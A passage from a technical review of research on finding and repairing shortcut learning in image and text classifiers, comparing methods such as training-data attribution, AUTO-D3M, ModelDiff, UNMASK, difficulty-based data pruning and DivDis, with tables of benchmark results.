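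The researchers planted shortcuts in three datasets: hand X-rays sorted into five age categories, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag marked children before puberty.

They then checked that each network had really learned the shortcut. For a shortcut c planted in class j, the spurious score is

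$$SC_{c,j} = P\big(f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

To estimate it, they took images that lacked the shortcut and that the network did not assign to class j, added the shortcut, and counted how many the network now assigned to j. They called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85. A "normal" network had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts.

The main test simulates the engineer's position by comparing explanations of a spurious and a normal network's predictions on images without the shortcut. If the explanations look alike, someone who inspects only such images has no reason for concern. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on three kinds of explanation: heat maps of the important pixels, importance scores for concepts the user names, and rankings of training images by influence.

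They trained a linear model to imitate the network and ranked the training images by their influence on the linear model, not on the network itself. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87. For each ranking, they calculated the share of top-ranked images that belonged to the query's true class, then used a statistical test to compare this share between the spurious and normal networks.

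When the query contained the shortcut, spurious networks gave high ranks to more training images containing it than normal networks did. This held for all three shortcuts, including the blur, which the heat maps mostly did not show. With ordinary queries, spurious and normal networks did not differ significantly.

In a separate study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

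| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The median rating fell below the midpoint only when participants knew about possible shortcuts and saw concept scores for a spurious model. Participants who saw influential training images gave a median rating of 3 in all four cases, so the images did not help them tell normal and spurious models apart. Among participants who were not told about shortcuts, the images lowered the rating of both models from 4 to 3, which suggests that the images only made people more cautious in general.

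### The argument and its premises

Adebayo and colleagues give a reason to expect these results. Their argument has three premises:

- Attribution explains a prediction on a query, so someone has to supply the query.
- The ranking reveals a shortcut only if the query contains it.
- Someone who does not suspect the shortcut has no reason to choose such a query.

If all three hold, attribution can confirm a suspicion but cannot create one.

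Attribution needs a query, but nobody has to pick it by hand. A developer can compute scores for every held-out example. With TRAK, this takes only one gradient per example per network. Self-influence uses each training example as its own query. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reverses the usual procedure and uses each incoming input as the query.

The method in this 2026 paper measures how strongly trusted examples influence the model's prediction on a new input, and flags the input as suspicious if none of them explains the prediction. It needs neither the training set nor a correct label for the input. But if the trusted examples also contain the shortcut, they will probably explain the prediction, and the method won't flag the input.

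The premise that the query must contain the shortcut excludes no Waterbirds queries, because the shortcut is the background and every image has one. The premise matters more for a shortcut like a hospital tag, which is absent from most images.

The experimental support for this premise is also weak, because Adebayo and colleagues judged the rankings only by class membership. If every pre-puberty X-ray has the tag and one of them is the query, a network that relies on the tag will rank other tagged X-rays highest. They all belong to the correct class, so the network gets a perfect score because of its shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues noticed this and warn that the measure can give "illusory confidence" in a spurious model. For queries without the tag, two rankings can have the same share of images from the correct class but no images in common. Comparing the ranked images directly would have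 better tested whether ordinary queries reveal anything.

A developer who suspects no shortcut can still choose a revealing query by starting with the model's mistakes. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found a previously unreported problem this way in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For questions that a network had answered wrongly, the most influential training examples tended to have the same sentence structure as the query, such as "Is X the same as Y?". To test whether the network relied on this structure, the researchers changed such questions to "Is X different from Y?". Every answer should have flipped, but only 23% did.

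Mistakes help reveal a shortcut only if the held-out data contains counterexamples. If every pre-puberty X-ray from the hospital has a tag, the network may make no mistakes on held-out images from the same hospital. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest challenge for their approach is constructing a useful validation set. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* kept the shortcut strong in the validation data to imitate medical applications. That left too few minority examples for reliable model selection, and an automated tool that groups images by their heat maps worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance.

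The argument also leaves out that a person has to recognize what the influential examples have in common, which can fail even with a good query. Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted word cues in film reviews and asked nine graduate students in machine learning and language processing to find them. The students saw reviews that the network had misclassified, and they knew that the cue was a word associated with positive or negative reviews. With influential training reviews that had no highlighting, they identified 3.7% of the cues and mostly gave up early. They identified 31.6% from highlighted words in the test reviews and 47.0% from highlighted words in the training reviews.

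### Letting the attribution scores form the groups

Jain and colleagues avoid choosing a query by using all validation examples and letting the scores divide them into groups. They assume that the examples on which a shortcut fails depend on different training examples than the rest do. Their method, AUTO-D3M, has four steps for each class:

1. Compute the TRAK scores of all training examples for each validation example, and stack these lists as the rows of a matrix.
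2. Find the matrix's top principal component v, the direction along which the rows vary most.
3. Project each row τ(z) onto v and split the validation examples at a threshold λ, so that example z belongs to one group if τ(z)ᵀv ≥ λ and to the other if not.
4. Treat the two groups as if they were group labels, and run D3M to delete the training examples that most harm the worse groups.

The ten-example regression shows why this can work. Averaging the scores over a random sample of queries hid the difference between majority and minority examples, but AUTO-D3M keeps a separate list of scores for each query. The list for a majority query contains nine scores of 0.0133 and one of −0.028, and the list for the minority query contains nine of −0.0044 and one of 0.385. The top principal component is the direction from one list to the other, and the projections are about −0.03 for every majority query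 and 0.38 for the minority query. Any threshold between these values separates the minority query from the others, although the calculation uses no information about the background.

On the benchmarks, the worst-group accuracies in percent were:

| Method | Group labels used | CelebA age | CelebA hair | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
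| AUTO-D3M | none | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| D3M | validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |

AUTO-D3M achieved most of D3M's gain on every task except age, where it gained slightly more than D3M. Jain and colleagues did not use group labels to choose settings or select the final model either. On Waterbirds, though, Kumar's blur test reached 80.8% from a similar baseline, also without group labels. The blur test needs only two predictions per training image from one trained network, so the Waterbirds result alone does not justify training 100 networks.

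People still choose the threshold λ and the mix of examples in the validation set. The threshold always places 35% of a class's validation examples in the group with lower accuracy, whatever the true share of minority examples. This suits Waterbirds, where half of the validation images in each class are minority examples. The lower group can consist entirely of waterbirds on land, although it holds only about 93 of the 133. If the validation set had the same mix as the training set, only 5% of waterbirds would be on land, so at least 85% of the lower group would be waterbirds on water. In the regression, a lower group of three would contain the minority query and two majority queries. The average score of each majority example would rise from −0.0044 to 0.0074, so examples that harm the minority prediction would appear to help.

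The other choice was on MultiNLI, where Jain and colleagues inspected several components and picked the one that separated sentences with and without negation, rather than using the top component. They knew negation was the shortcut. The 75.0% therefore shows that the scores contain information about negation, but not that someone unaware of the shortcut would have found it.

ImageNet provides a better test because it has no group labels for shortcuts. Jain and colleagues computed the top component for seven classes, using a tenth of the training set as validation data, and looked at the images at its two ends. For cauliflower, the component separated white from yellow and uncooked from cooked. They then repaired four of the classes with the automatic groups. The table compares the percentage-point gains in accuracy on the worse group with the gains from groups they had sorted by hand.

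| Class | Feature that differs between the groups | Hand-sorted groups | Automatic groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf | red coat | 29.8 | 16.7 |
| Strawberry | on a plate | 16.3 | 14.9 |
| Cauliflower | cooked | 15.9 | 15.8 |
| Tench | person in the picture | 8.8 | 1.9 |

The automatic groups worked about as well as the hand-sorted ones for strawberries and cauliflowers. The gain for tench is too small to mean much, since each of the 50 test images is worth at least two points. Other researchers had already described these weaknesses of ImageNet models, but the algorithm had no information about them. Its results contradict the strong version of Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion, that someone has to suspect a shortcut before attribution can reveal it.

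However, a principal component only shows where predictions depend on different training images. This could happen because of a shortcut or because a class contains two harmless varieties, so a person still has to decide whether the difference matters.

### Why no method can work without assumptions

If a classifier's mistakes can count as a group, every imperfect classifier has a worst-group accuracy of zero. Worst-group accuracy therefore cannot rank imperfect classifiers without a restriction on which groups count.

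The training data alone cannot show which feature is the shortcut. If the hospital tag and the age category always agree, someone who wants to estimate age and someone who wants to sort the X-rays by tag have the same training set with the same labels. A procedure that uses only this data must produce the same result for both, and that result will be wrong for one of them if the tag and the age category ever disagree.

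Jain and colleagues consider only groups whose predictions depend on their own set of training examples. This restriction is reasonable for Waterbirds, where predictions for waterbirds on land depend heavily on the few training images of waterbirds on land.

AUTO-D3M fails in the situation that Adebayo and colleagues set up. If every available pre-puberty X-ray has the tag, the images do not differ in whether the shortcut works, and the top component will reflect some other difference between them. The two papers' results are therefore compatible. AUTO-D3M can find an unsuspected shortcut only if the validation data contains enough exceptions to it.

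### Comparing two training procedures

A second training procedure can provide the missing contrast. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, compare how two procedures use the same training set. They estimate a datamodel for every test image under each procedure and scale each list of coefficients to length one. For test image x, let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two lists. They subtract from θ₁ the part that points in the same direction as θ₂:

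$$\theta_{1\setminus 2} = \theta_1 - (\theta_1^\top\theta_2)\,\theta_2$$

The remainder describes training examples that matter under the first procedure but not under the second. The principal components of these remainders identify groups of test images that the two procedures handle differently. A person looks at each group, guesses which feature the images share, adds it to other images and checks whether the predictions change.

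One comparison on Waterbirds was between networks pretrained on ImageNet and networks trained from scratch. One group of test images contained yellow landbirds, and another contained landbirds with human faces in the background. Adding a yellow patch to images raised the average confidence in "landbird" by 12 percentage points for networks trained from scratch and lowered it by 4 points for pretrained ones. Adding a face raised it by 4 points for pretrained networks and lowered it by 1 point for those trained from scratch.

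Nobody had planted these two shortcuts, and most researchers who use Waterbirds look only at whether the background shows land or water. The edits also give evidence that the networks respond to the features, which a ranking of training examples alone does not. In another comparison, randomly cropping and flipping training images, a common technique, made networks rely more on spider webs to recognize spiders. These networks were more accurate overall (89% compared with 81%), so accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

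The subtraction also removes any shortcut that both procedures rely on in the same way. If the networks with and without pretraining had depended equally on water, ModelDiff would not have detected it. A developer therefore needs to choose a second procedure that avoids the shortcut, without knowing what the shortcut is. Trying several very different procedures might help, but each one requires training many networks. Shah and colleagues did, however, obtain similar groups with a tenth as many networks as in their main experiments.

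A model that matches images with text can also help to name the shared feature. It returned "yellow", "canary" and "lemon" for one Waterbirds group, and "florists", "florist" and "faces" for the other. Names like "florists" may be wrong, so the final test by editing images is necessary.

### Proposing many cues and testing them

Another approach is to suspect as many shortcuts as possible and test them all. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this for text classifiers without using attribution to training examples:

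1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests select patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. A language model edits texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. The pattern's program confirms the removal, and a different language model checks the label.
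4. The pattern counts as a shortcut if these edits significantly lower the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label.

On MultiNLI, the language model proposed 625 patterns, and the statistical steps reduced them to ten. BERT relied on nine of these, and RoBERTa, a similar network with more pretraining, relied on six. Both models used word overlap and negation. Removing the overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of "entailment" by about 15 percentage points.

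The pattern that failed the test on both networks was the one most strongly associated with a label. It combines "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, which raises the odds of a contradiction about tenfold. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model does not necessarily use a strong association in the data. But removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as for some confirmed shortcuts. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few cases for a reliable test.

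The programs can also sort training texts into groups for repairing a model. On CivilComments, a toxic-comment detection task, Ravuru and Srivastava used these groups in place of hand-labeled ones for Deep Feature Reweighting. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reported with hand-labeled groups. With groups based on single words that predict the label, it reached only 64.8%. The proposed patterns covered six of the eight demographic identities that human annotators had recorded, but missed "male" and "female".

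UNMASK still relies on a shortcut being suspected before it can be found, but makes this easy by having a language model produce hundreds of guesses. Its success on MultiNLI is weaker evidence than it appears, because word overlap and negation are well-known shortcuts, and the language model's training data may have included papers describing them. The patterns it found in RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models, include length and formatting, which are also familiar. The researchers ran only the first two steps of UNMASK on RewardBench2, so those results describe the data, not what any reward model has learned.

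Rewriting a text to remove one pattern can change its other properties, and the method often removes several patterns together, so the measured drop may overstate the effect of each one. In a check of 100 edited texts, 94 still had the correct label. The search covers only patterns that a short program can detect, which excludes shortcuts based on topic or writing style.

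## Whether a few examples or the whole dataset produce the shortcut

Even if a developer knows the shortcut and has perfect attribution scores, deleting examples will repair the model only if a limited number of them account for its reliance on the shortcut. In D3M's experiments, deleting majority images by score worked better than deleting them at random, which suggests that some do more harm than others. The opposing view is that the shortcut is a property of the whole dataset. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut becomes easier to learn as its correlation with the label grows, and every majority example adds a little to that correlation.

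### The same line on easy and hard images

In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) tested whether it matters which images contain a shortcut. They first trained a small network on CIFAR-10 for ten passes through the data, then used the EL2N score to measure its error on each training image. Ordinary CIFAR-10 has no strong shortcut, so a large error suggests that the image's core feature is hard to learn.

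They then drew a vertical line through the middle of 100 training images of one class and trained a new network. For the test, they drew the same line on every image of a second class and counted how many the network assigned to the first.

The 100 images were 2% of their class and 0.2% of the training set. The network misclassified nearly all the test images with the line when these 100 were the hardest images of the class, but almost none when they were the easiest, even with a wider line. Between these extremes, errors rose faster than image difficulty.

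The network trained with the line on easy images relied on it during the first passes through the data but had largely stopped by the end of training, whereas reliance persisted or grew when the line was on hard images.

A test on MultiNLI gave a similar result. Mulchandani and Kim removed all sentence pairs with negation words, then added the word "never" to 100 of the 57,498 remaining contradictions. Worst-group accuracy, measured on examples from the other classes with "never" added, was 1.0% when they chose the hardest contradictions and 55.2% when they chose the easiest. It was 67.4% when they added no words in training. Both choices lowered accuracy, but the hardest contradictions lowered it over five times as much as the easiest.

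Some of the hardest images may have wrong labels. If a photograph of a truck is labeled "car", nothing in it except the line predicts that label. Mulchandani and Kim do not report how many of their 100 hardest images were mislabeled.

### What the core feature leaves unexplained

A small regression shows why difficulty matters so much. Suppose it predicts a label of 1 or −1 from a core feature, and k training examples also contain a pattern of size a, such as the line. The regression minimizes half the squared error plus λ/2 times the squared weights. Setting the derivative with respect to the pattern's weight to zero gives the amount p that the pattern adds to a prediction:

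$$p = \bar r\,\frac{ka^2}{ka^2+\lambda}$$

Here r̄ is the label minus the core feature's contribution to the prediction, averaged over the k examples with the pattern. If the core feature already explains these examples, r̄ is close to zero and the regression hardly uses the pattern. The fraction approaches 1 quickly as k grows, so having more than a handful of examples makes little difference.

This fits how reliance on the line changed during training. Early on, the weight on the core feature is small and r̄ is large for all images. As that weight grows, r̄ falls toward zero for easy images but stays large for hard ones.

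The formula also predicts that deleting easy examples won't help. Take 100 examples with the pattern, all labeled 1. The core feature leaves 0.08 unexplained in 90 of them and 0.8 in the other ten. With a and λ equal to 1 and the core weight held fixed, the pattern's effect is:

| Examples with the pattern that remain | Effect p |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.15 |
| The 90 easy ones | 0.08 |
| The 10 hard ones | 0.73 |
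| 3 of the hard ones | 0.60 |

Deleting the ten hard examples halves the effect, but deleting the 97 easiest quadruples it because the remaining three all require the pattern.

Mulchandani and Kim found much the same pattern with a natural feature. They trained a network to tell men from women on CelebA photographs in which only men wore glasses. The paper's appendix lists 2,500 men with glasses, 2,500 men without and 5,000 women without. The network then did badly on women with glasses. Deleting the hardest 10% of the men with glasses raised accuracy on these women significantly, with little change in overall accuracy. Deleting up to 97% from the easy end brought no improvement. (The paper describes the 10% as 1% of the training set, but the appendix's numbers imply 250 images, or 2.5%.)

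The CelebA experiment is better evidence than the line experiment that a few examples produce the shortcut. In CelebA, 2,500 images contained the shortcut, and a small part of them caused most of the harm. Only 100 images contained it in the line experiment, so no others could have been responsible.

### Which hard examples to delete

Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the examples that an early network misclassifies, while Mulchandani and Kim delete hard examples. Both can work because a high error has different causes in different datasets.

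Mulchandani and Kim compared two versions of CIFAR-10, each with a shortcut added to randomly chosen images. When the shortcut was strong, almost all the images with it were in the easier half of the dataset, because the shortcut made them easy to classify. When it was only slightly stronger than the core feature, these images were spread evenly over all levels of difficulty. The weak shortcut still did harm, as 13.8% of the test images with it were misclassified, compared with 58.0% for the strong one.

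Deleting the hardest tenth of a dataset with a weak shortcut therefore removes about a tenth of the examples that contain the shortcut, specifically those whose core features are hard. With a strong shortcut, the hardest examples are mostly minority examples, so deleting them does harm. In the regression, a counterexample has the pattern but the label −1, so its unexplained part is negative and lowers r̄. Deleting a hard counterexample increases reliance on the pattern, while deleting a hard majority example reduces it.

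Mulchandani and Kim condense this into two rules in their conference slides:

- If the shortcut is weak, delete the hardest examples.
- If the shortcut is strong, delete the hardest examples among those that contain it.

The first rule needs no group labels. It deletes the same proportion of each class, and no settings were tuned. It improved accuracy on women with glasses in CelebA and helped on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes with strong background cues. On Hard ImageNet, a network had mistaken dog sleds for skis because both appear with snow, trees and people.

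The second rule needs group labels for the training set, since a developer has to know which examples contain the shortcut. The results, in percent, were:

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.8 | 98.1 | 65.9 | 82.8 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 93.3 | 72.6 | 78.6 |
| GroupDRO | 86.0 | 93.2 | 77.7 | 81.4 |
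| DFR, using training images | 90.2 | 97.0 | 71.5 | 82.5 |
| Deleting hard majority examples | 90.9 | 92.5 | 75.9 | 81.1 |

Mulchandani and Kim call these results state of the art, although GroupDRO did better on MultiNLI. They also left out the version of DFR that uses the balanced validation set, which reached 92.9% on Waterbirds.

The Waterbirds result does not show that choosing images by difficulty helped. The method also made the two classes equal in size, which requires deleting at least 2,569 of the 3,682 landbirds. Fazla and Hashemi reached 92.7% by selecting images at random from balanced groups. The MultiNLI evidence is stronger because deleting hard examples with negation raised worst-group accuracy, while deleting easy ones did not.

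### Telling a strong shortcut from a weak one

A developer who doesn't know the shortcut cannot easily tell which rule applies, because they would need to know which examples contain the shortcut to check whether those examples are spread evenly over difficulty. Applying the first rule by mistake could remove most of the counterexamples.

Dharmasiri and colleagues measured the effect of keeping only the hardest or the easiest 40% of a dataset. They measure a shortcut's strength by its bias level, which is the largest ratio of a feature's frequency in one class to its frequency in the whole dataset. On Waterbirds, water appears behind 95% of waterbirds and 26% of all birds, so the bias level is 3.67. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for seven of their ten datasets.

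| Dataset | Bias level | Hardest 40% | Random 40% | Easiest 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10.38 | 87.2 | 62.0 | 0.0 |
| Waterbirds | 3.67 | 74.6 | 58.2 | 30.2 |
| MultiNLI | 2.28 | 46.0 | 60.5 | 46.0 |
| UrbanCars, backgrounds | 1.90 | 52.0 | 44.8 | 15.6 |
| CelebA hair | 1.62 | 38.3 | 58.9 | 79.0 |
| CivilComments | 1.45 | 63.0 | 77.4 | 43.2 |
| MetaShift | 1.41 | 78.5 | 73.8 | 58.6 |

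The first two rows fit the explanation well. Keeping the easiest 40% of Waterbirds gave about the same accuracy as removing all 240 minority images, which Roder and Schweighofer measured at 33.4%. CelebA hair shows the reverse, as expected for a weak shortcut. But keeping the easiest examples did badly on CivilComments and MetaShift, which have even lower bias levels. A developer therefore can't use the bias level to decide whether to delete the easiest or the hardest examples.

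CelebA hair is also an awkward example of a weak shortcut, since Mulchandani and Kim class it as a strong one. The reversal may come from the way Dharmasiri and colleagues balanced the classes. A balanced 40% subset would need about 32,500 photographs of blond people, but the dataset has only about 24,000. Every subset therefore contained all the blond people, including the 1,387 blond men, and difficulty affected only which people without blond hair were chosen. The hardest of these probably include many with light brown hair. A network trained without them may label more faces "blond", which would improve accuracy on blond men but cause more errors on people who aren't blond. Average accuracy did fall, from 93.4% with the random subset to 88.0%.

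Dharmasiri and colleagues also used group labels to compare small subsets with the same number of examples from each group. On Waterbirds and a version of UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy was no better with the hardest examples from each group than with random ones, and was sometimes worse. This is consistent with Mulchandani and Kim's claim that hard examples can do harm even when the groups are balanced.

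Fazla and Hashemi score the shortcut and the core feature separately, partly to deal with missing group labels. For larger subsets, they keep the likely counterexamples and drop the other images with the hardest core features. For small subsets, they draw from all levels of core difficulty, because the easiest images alone would be too similar to one another. The core score seems to measure what it should. For the 100 Waterbirds images where it was highest, it had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with difficulty scores from a network trained on the birds without backgrounds. A developer without group labels has better grounds for deleting an image with a low shortcut score and a high core score than one that merely has a high loss.

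### Three planted images, and two deletions that failed

*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) studied how few examples can create a shortcut. The researchers added a pattern to a few randomly chosen training images of one class in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Each dataset has 50,000 to 60,000 training images. They also added the pattern to test images and measured how often this raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1.

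When the pattern was strong random noise over the whole image, one to three planted examples were enough for a clear increase. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would not have noticed.

This need not conflict with the 100 easy images whose line had almost no effect, because the experiments measured different things. A rise of 0.1 in a probability often leaves the predicted class unchanged. Accuracy on images with the pattern began to fall further only at around 10 to 100 planted examples. The noise also changed many more pixels than the line did. Yang and colleagues found stronger effects from patterns that changed the image more, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.98 on the three datasets. The networks they tested on CIFAR-10 learned almost nothing from a few examples when the pattern was a small square. In the regression formula,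 a larger *a* likewise means that fewer examples produce most of the effect.

They also tested natural contexts, such as autumn scenery, in a dataset of objects photographed in different surroundings. They removed one context from the training set, then put back a few images of a single class in that context. In five of nine trials, putting back ten images significantly increased the number of other objects in that context that the network misclassified as that class.

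Deletion should be easy in this setting, because the experimenters know exactly which examples created the shortcut. Yang and colleagues planted between 3 and 100 examples with the noise pattern and tried two ways to remove their effect without training again from scratch:

1. Incremental retraining continues to train the finished network on the data without the planted examples. They did this for 70 passes, as many as in the original training.
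2. Group influence uses an influence function to estimate how the parameters would change without the planted examples, and changes them accordingly.

Neither worked. On all three datasets, the pattern affected the networks about as much as before.

The regression suggests why. When no remaining example contains the pattern, the training error no longer depends on the pattern's weight, so further training changes that weight only through the penalty and, without a penalty, leaves it unchanged. The weights of a real network also serve other purposes, so this explains the first failure only loosely.

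The influence estimate fails for a different reason. If the core weight stays fixed, removing all k examples reduces the pattern's effect from p to zero, but the influence function predicts a reduction of only

$$p\,\frac{\lambda}{ka^2+\lambda}$$

With a and λ equal to 1, that is a quarter of the effect for three examples and 1% for 100. The regression already fits these examples well by using the pattern, so their gradients are small. The formula also uses the Hessian from before the deletion, as in the ten-example regression, and here the resulting error grows with the number of deleted examples.

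Full retraining would have removed the shortcut, since the remaining data does not contain the pattern. The failures are therefore not a reason to stop looking for the responsible examples. However, a developer who has found them should train a new model without them rather than adjust the old one, and retraining is expensive for large models.

Penalizing large weights or adding noise to the inputs during training weakened such shortcuts without requiring anyone to find the examples. Yang and colleagues report that neither prevented them completely.

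### When the shortcut agrees with every label

In the examples so far, some training images lacked the shortcut or contradicted it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes the share of these minority examples as something a learner can exploit to avoid the shortcut. If that share is zero, deleting examples cannot separate the shortcut from the intended feature, because a rule that uses only the shortcut and is correct on the whole dataset is also correct on any part of it. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training.

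The ten-example regression shows what deletion does here. Without the minority example, m identical majority examples remain, and the weights are

$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{0.5\,m}{1+1.25\,m},\qquad w_{\text{background}} = \frac{m}{1+1.25\,m}$$

The background has twice the weight of the core feature however many examples the developer deletes. The prediction for the minority example is −0.551 with nine majority examples and −0.333 with one, so it always has the wrong sign. Adding a single minority example to the nine, however, made the prediction positive.

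Real examples differ in difficulty, so deleting some could still change which feature a network happens to learn. But the remaining data would give no reason to prefer the core feature, as with the hospital tag that always matched the age category.

In the CelebA experiment with glasses, every person with glasses in the training set was a man, but 7,500 of the 10,000 people had no glasses. A developer could delete everyone with glasses and still train a useful classifier. If every image contained a feature that gives away its label, deleting those images would leave no training data.

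Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, extend this argument to all functions whose error on the training distribution is below a small ε, since these make nearly identical predictions there. They also report that methods such as GroupDRO and JTT fail when the shortcut and the intended feature fit the training data equally well. JTT, for instance, looks for training examples that a network relying on the shortcut gets wrong, and such data contains none.

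Their solution, DivDis, uses unlabeled data from the conditions of use and a few new labels:

1. Train one network with several output layers, called heads. Each head has to predict the training labels correctly.
2. At the same time, penalize statistical dependence between the heads' predictions on the unlabeled data, so that they come to use different features.
3. Find the unlabeled examples on which the heads disagree most and ask a person to label them.
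4. Keep the head that is most accurate on those examples.

If the training images show cows on grass and camels on sand, one head might learn to recognize the animal and another the ground. Labeling one image of a cow in the desert would then show which head to keep. In experiments with perfectly correlated shortcuts, DivDis with four new labels did better than two methods that fine-tuned a network on 128 labels.

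Penalizing dependence between heads works better than rewarding disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would disagree with it completely while using the same feature.

The unlabeled data must contain exceptions to the shortcut. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) shows this for a related approach, in which models label new images for each other. The task was to recognize blond hair, and in the labeled data all the women were blond and none of the men were. When the unlabeled images followed the same pattern, none of them contradicted the shortcut, and the standard model labeled almost all of them correctly. Collecting more data from the same source therefore does not help.

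If no exceptions exist, a developer can try to create them. *DDB* (2025) describes a method that edits training photographs with an image generator, for example by turning a dog into a cat without changing the surroundings. On MetaShift, the method discarded 75% of the cats it made from dogs, mainly because the original dog was very small or missing from the picture. If the region selected for editing includes part of the background, the edit can also carry the shortcut into the new image.

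## Whether attribution scores predict the result of retraining

D3M and similar repairs assume that if a developer deletes the lowest-scoring examples and retrains, the failing group will improve roughly as the attribution scores predict. Researchers usually test such predictions on random deletions, and the best method now predicts the effects of those almost perfectly. But to repair a shortcut, a developer deletes a large, one-sided set of examples, and there is much less evidence that the predictions hold for such deletions.

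### The linear datamodeling score

The standard test is the linear datamodeling score. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Draw m random subsets S₁, …, S_m of the training set, all of the same size, for example by dropping a random 1% of the examples each time.
2. Train a network on each subset and record its output f_q on the query.
3. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
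4. Calculate the Spearman correlation ρ, which compares the order of the predicted outputs with the order of the actual ones.

$$\text{LDS}(q)=\rho\Big(\Big[\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i(q)\Big]_{j=1}^{m},\;\big[f_q(S_j)\big]_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

A score of 1 means the two orders agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. Researchers usually average the score over many queries.

On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images dropped, the best earlier methods, TRAK and the influence-function method EK-FAC, scored about 0.25, while MAGIC scored 0.96. When Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned the small language model Gemma-2B to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other two methods did no better than guessing.

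The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAK. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, then asked how that run would have ended with different training data. TRAK estimates an average over many runs, so it cannot capture effects specific to one run.

### How MAGIC works

The usual influence function assumes that training has reached a minimum, and for a large network it also needs an approximate Hessian. MAGIC avoids both by differentiating the training process itself. Give every training example i a weight w_i, which is 1 in ordinary training. Each update then has the form

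$$s_{t+1}=h_t\Big(s_t,\;\sum_{i\in B_t}w_i\,\nabla\ell_i(s_t)\Big)$$

where s_t contains the network's parameters after t updates, together with any running averages that the training algorithm keeps. B_t is the batch of examples for that update, and h_t is the update rule. The final output is therefore a function of the weights, and its derivative with respect to w_i is the attribution score of example i. MAGIC calculates these derivatives by going through training backward:

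1. Calculate how the output on the query depends on the final parameters.
2. Go back one update. Calculate how the weight of each example in that batch affected the output through this update, and add the result to the example's score.
3. Calculate how the output depends on the parameters before this update, and repeat from step 2 until the start of training.

MAGIC's backward pass needs the parameters from every update. Keeping them all would take too much memory, so the algorithm stores a few and recomputes the rest. One query takes three to five times as much computation as training the network, or about 15 minutes on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10. TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower for a single query, but their running time hardly grows with more queries. MAGIC needs a new backward pass for each query.

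This limitation matters less for repairing a known shortcut, because any single number calculated from the model can serve as the query. For example, the average margin over all 133 validation images of waterbirds on land needs only one backward pass. D3M uses one average for each of four groups, so MAGIC could supply its scores with the computation of 12 to 20 training runs, compared with about 50 for the TRAK networks. However, these scores would apply to only one run, and Ilyas and Engstrom tested single examples rather than group averages. AUTO-D3M would take far more computation because it needs a separate list of scores for every validation image.

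MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the derivatives only slightly. Many standard training procedures do not meet this condition. One workaround is to train for a few hundred updates first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then do not account for whatever the network learned in those updates.

MAGIC's results suggest that earlier methods scored poorly mainly because they approximated the derivative badly. But even an exact derivative describes only small changes to the training set, and MAGIC's score fell as Ilyas and Engstrom dropped more of the data, up to 20%.

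### Why a good score may not carry over to debugging

Random deletion preserves the mix of groups. A random 1% of Waterbirds is 48 images, of which two or three are usually minority examples. On the CelebA age task, D3M instead deleted 10,000 examples selected because they harm the same groups. A random subset would almost never consist of such examples.

The score also omits information that a developer needs. All the subsets have the same size, so adding a constant to every example's attribution score shifts every prediction equally and leaves their order unchanged. But D3M deletes the examples with attribution scores below zero, so the constant can change which examples it deletes.

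In the ten-example regression, the first-order scores for the minority query get a perfect linear datamodeling score on half-size subsets because they correctly predict a higher output whenever the subset includes the minority example. If every majority example's score were +0.0044 instead of −0.0044, the linear datamodeling score would still be perfect. But a developer who deletes every example with a negative score would then delete none of the nine majority examples instead of all of them.

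Averaging over queries can hide a method's failure on minority examples. If 5% of queries are minority examples, a method that scores 0.9 on the majority and 0 on the minority still averages 0.86.

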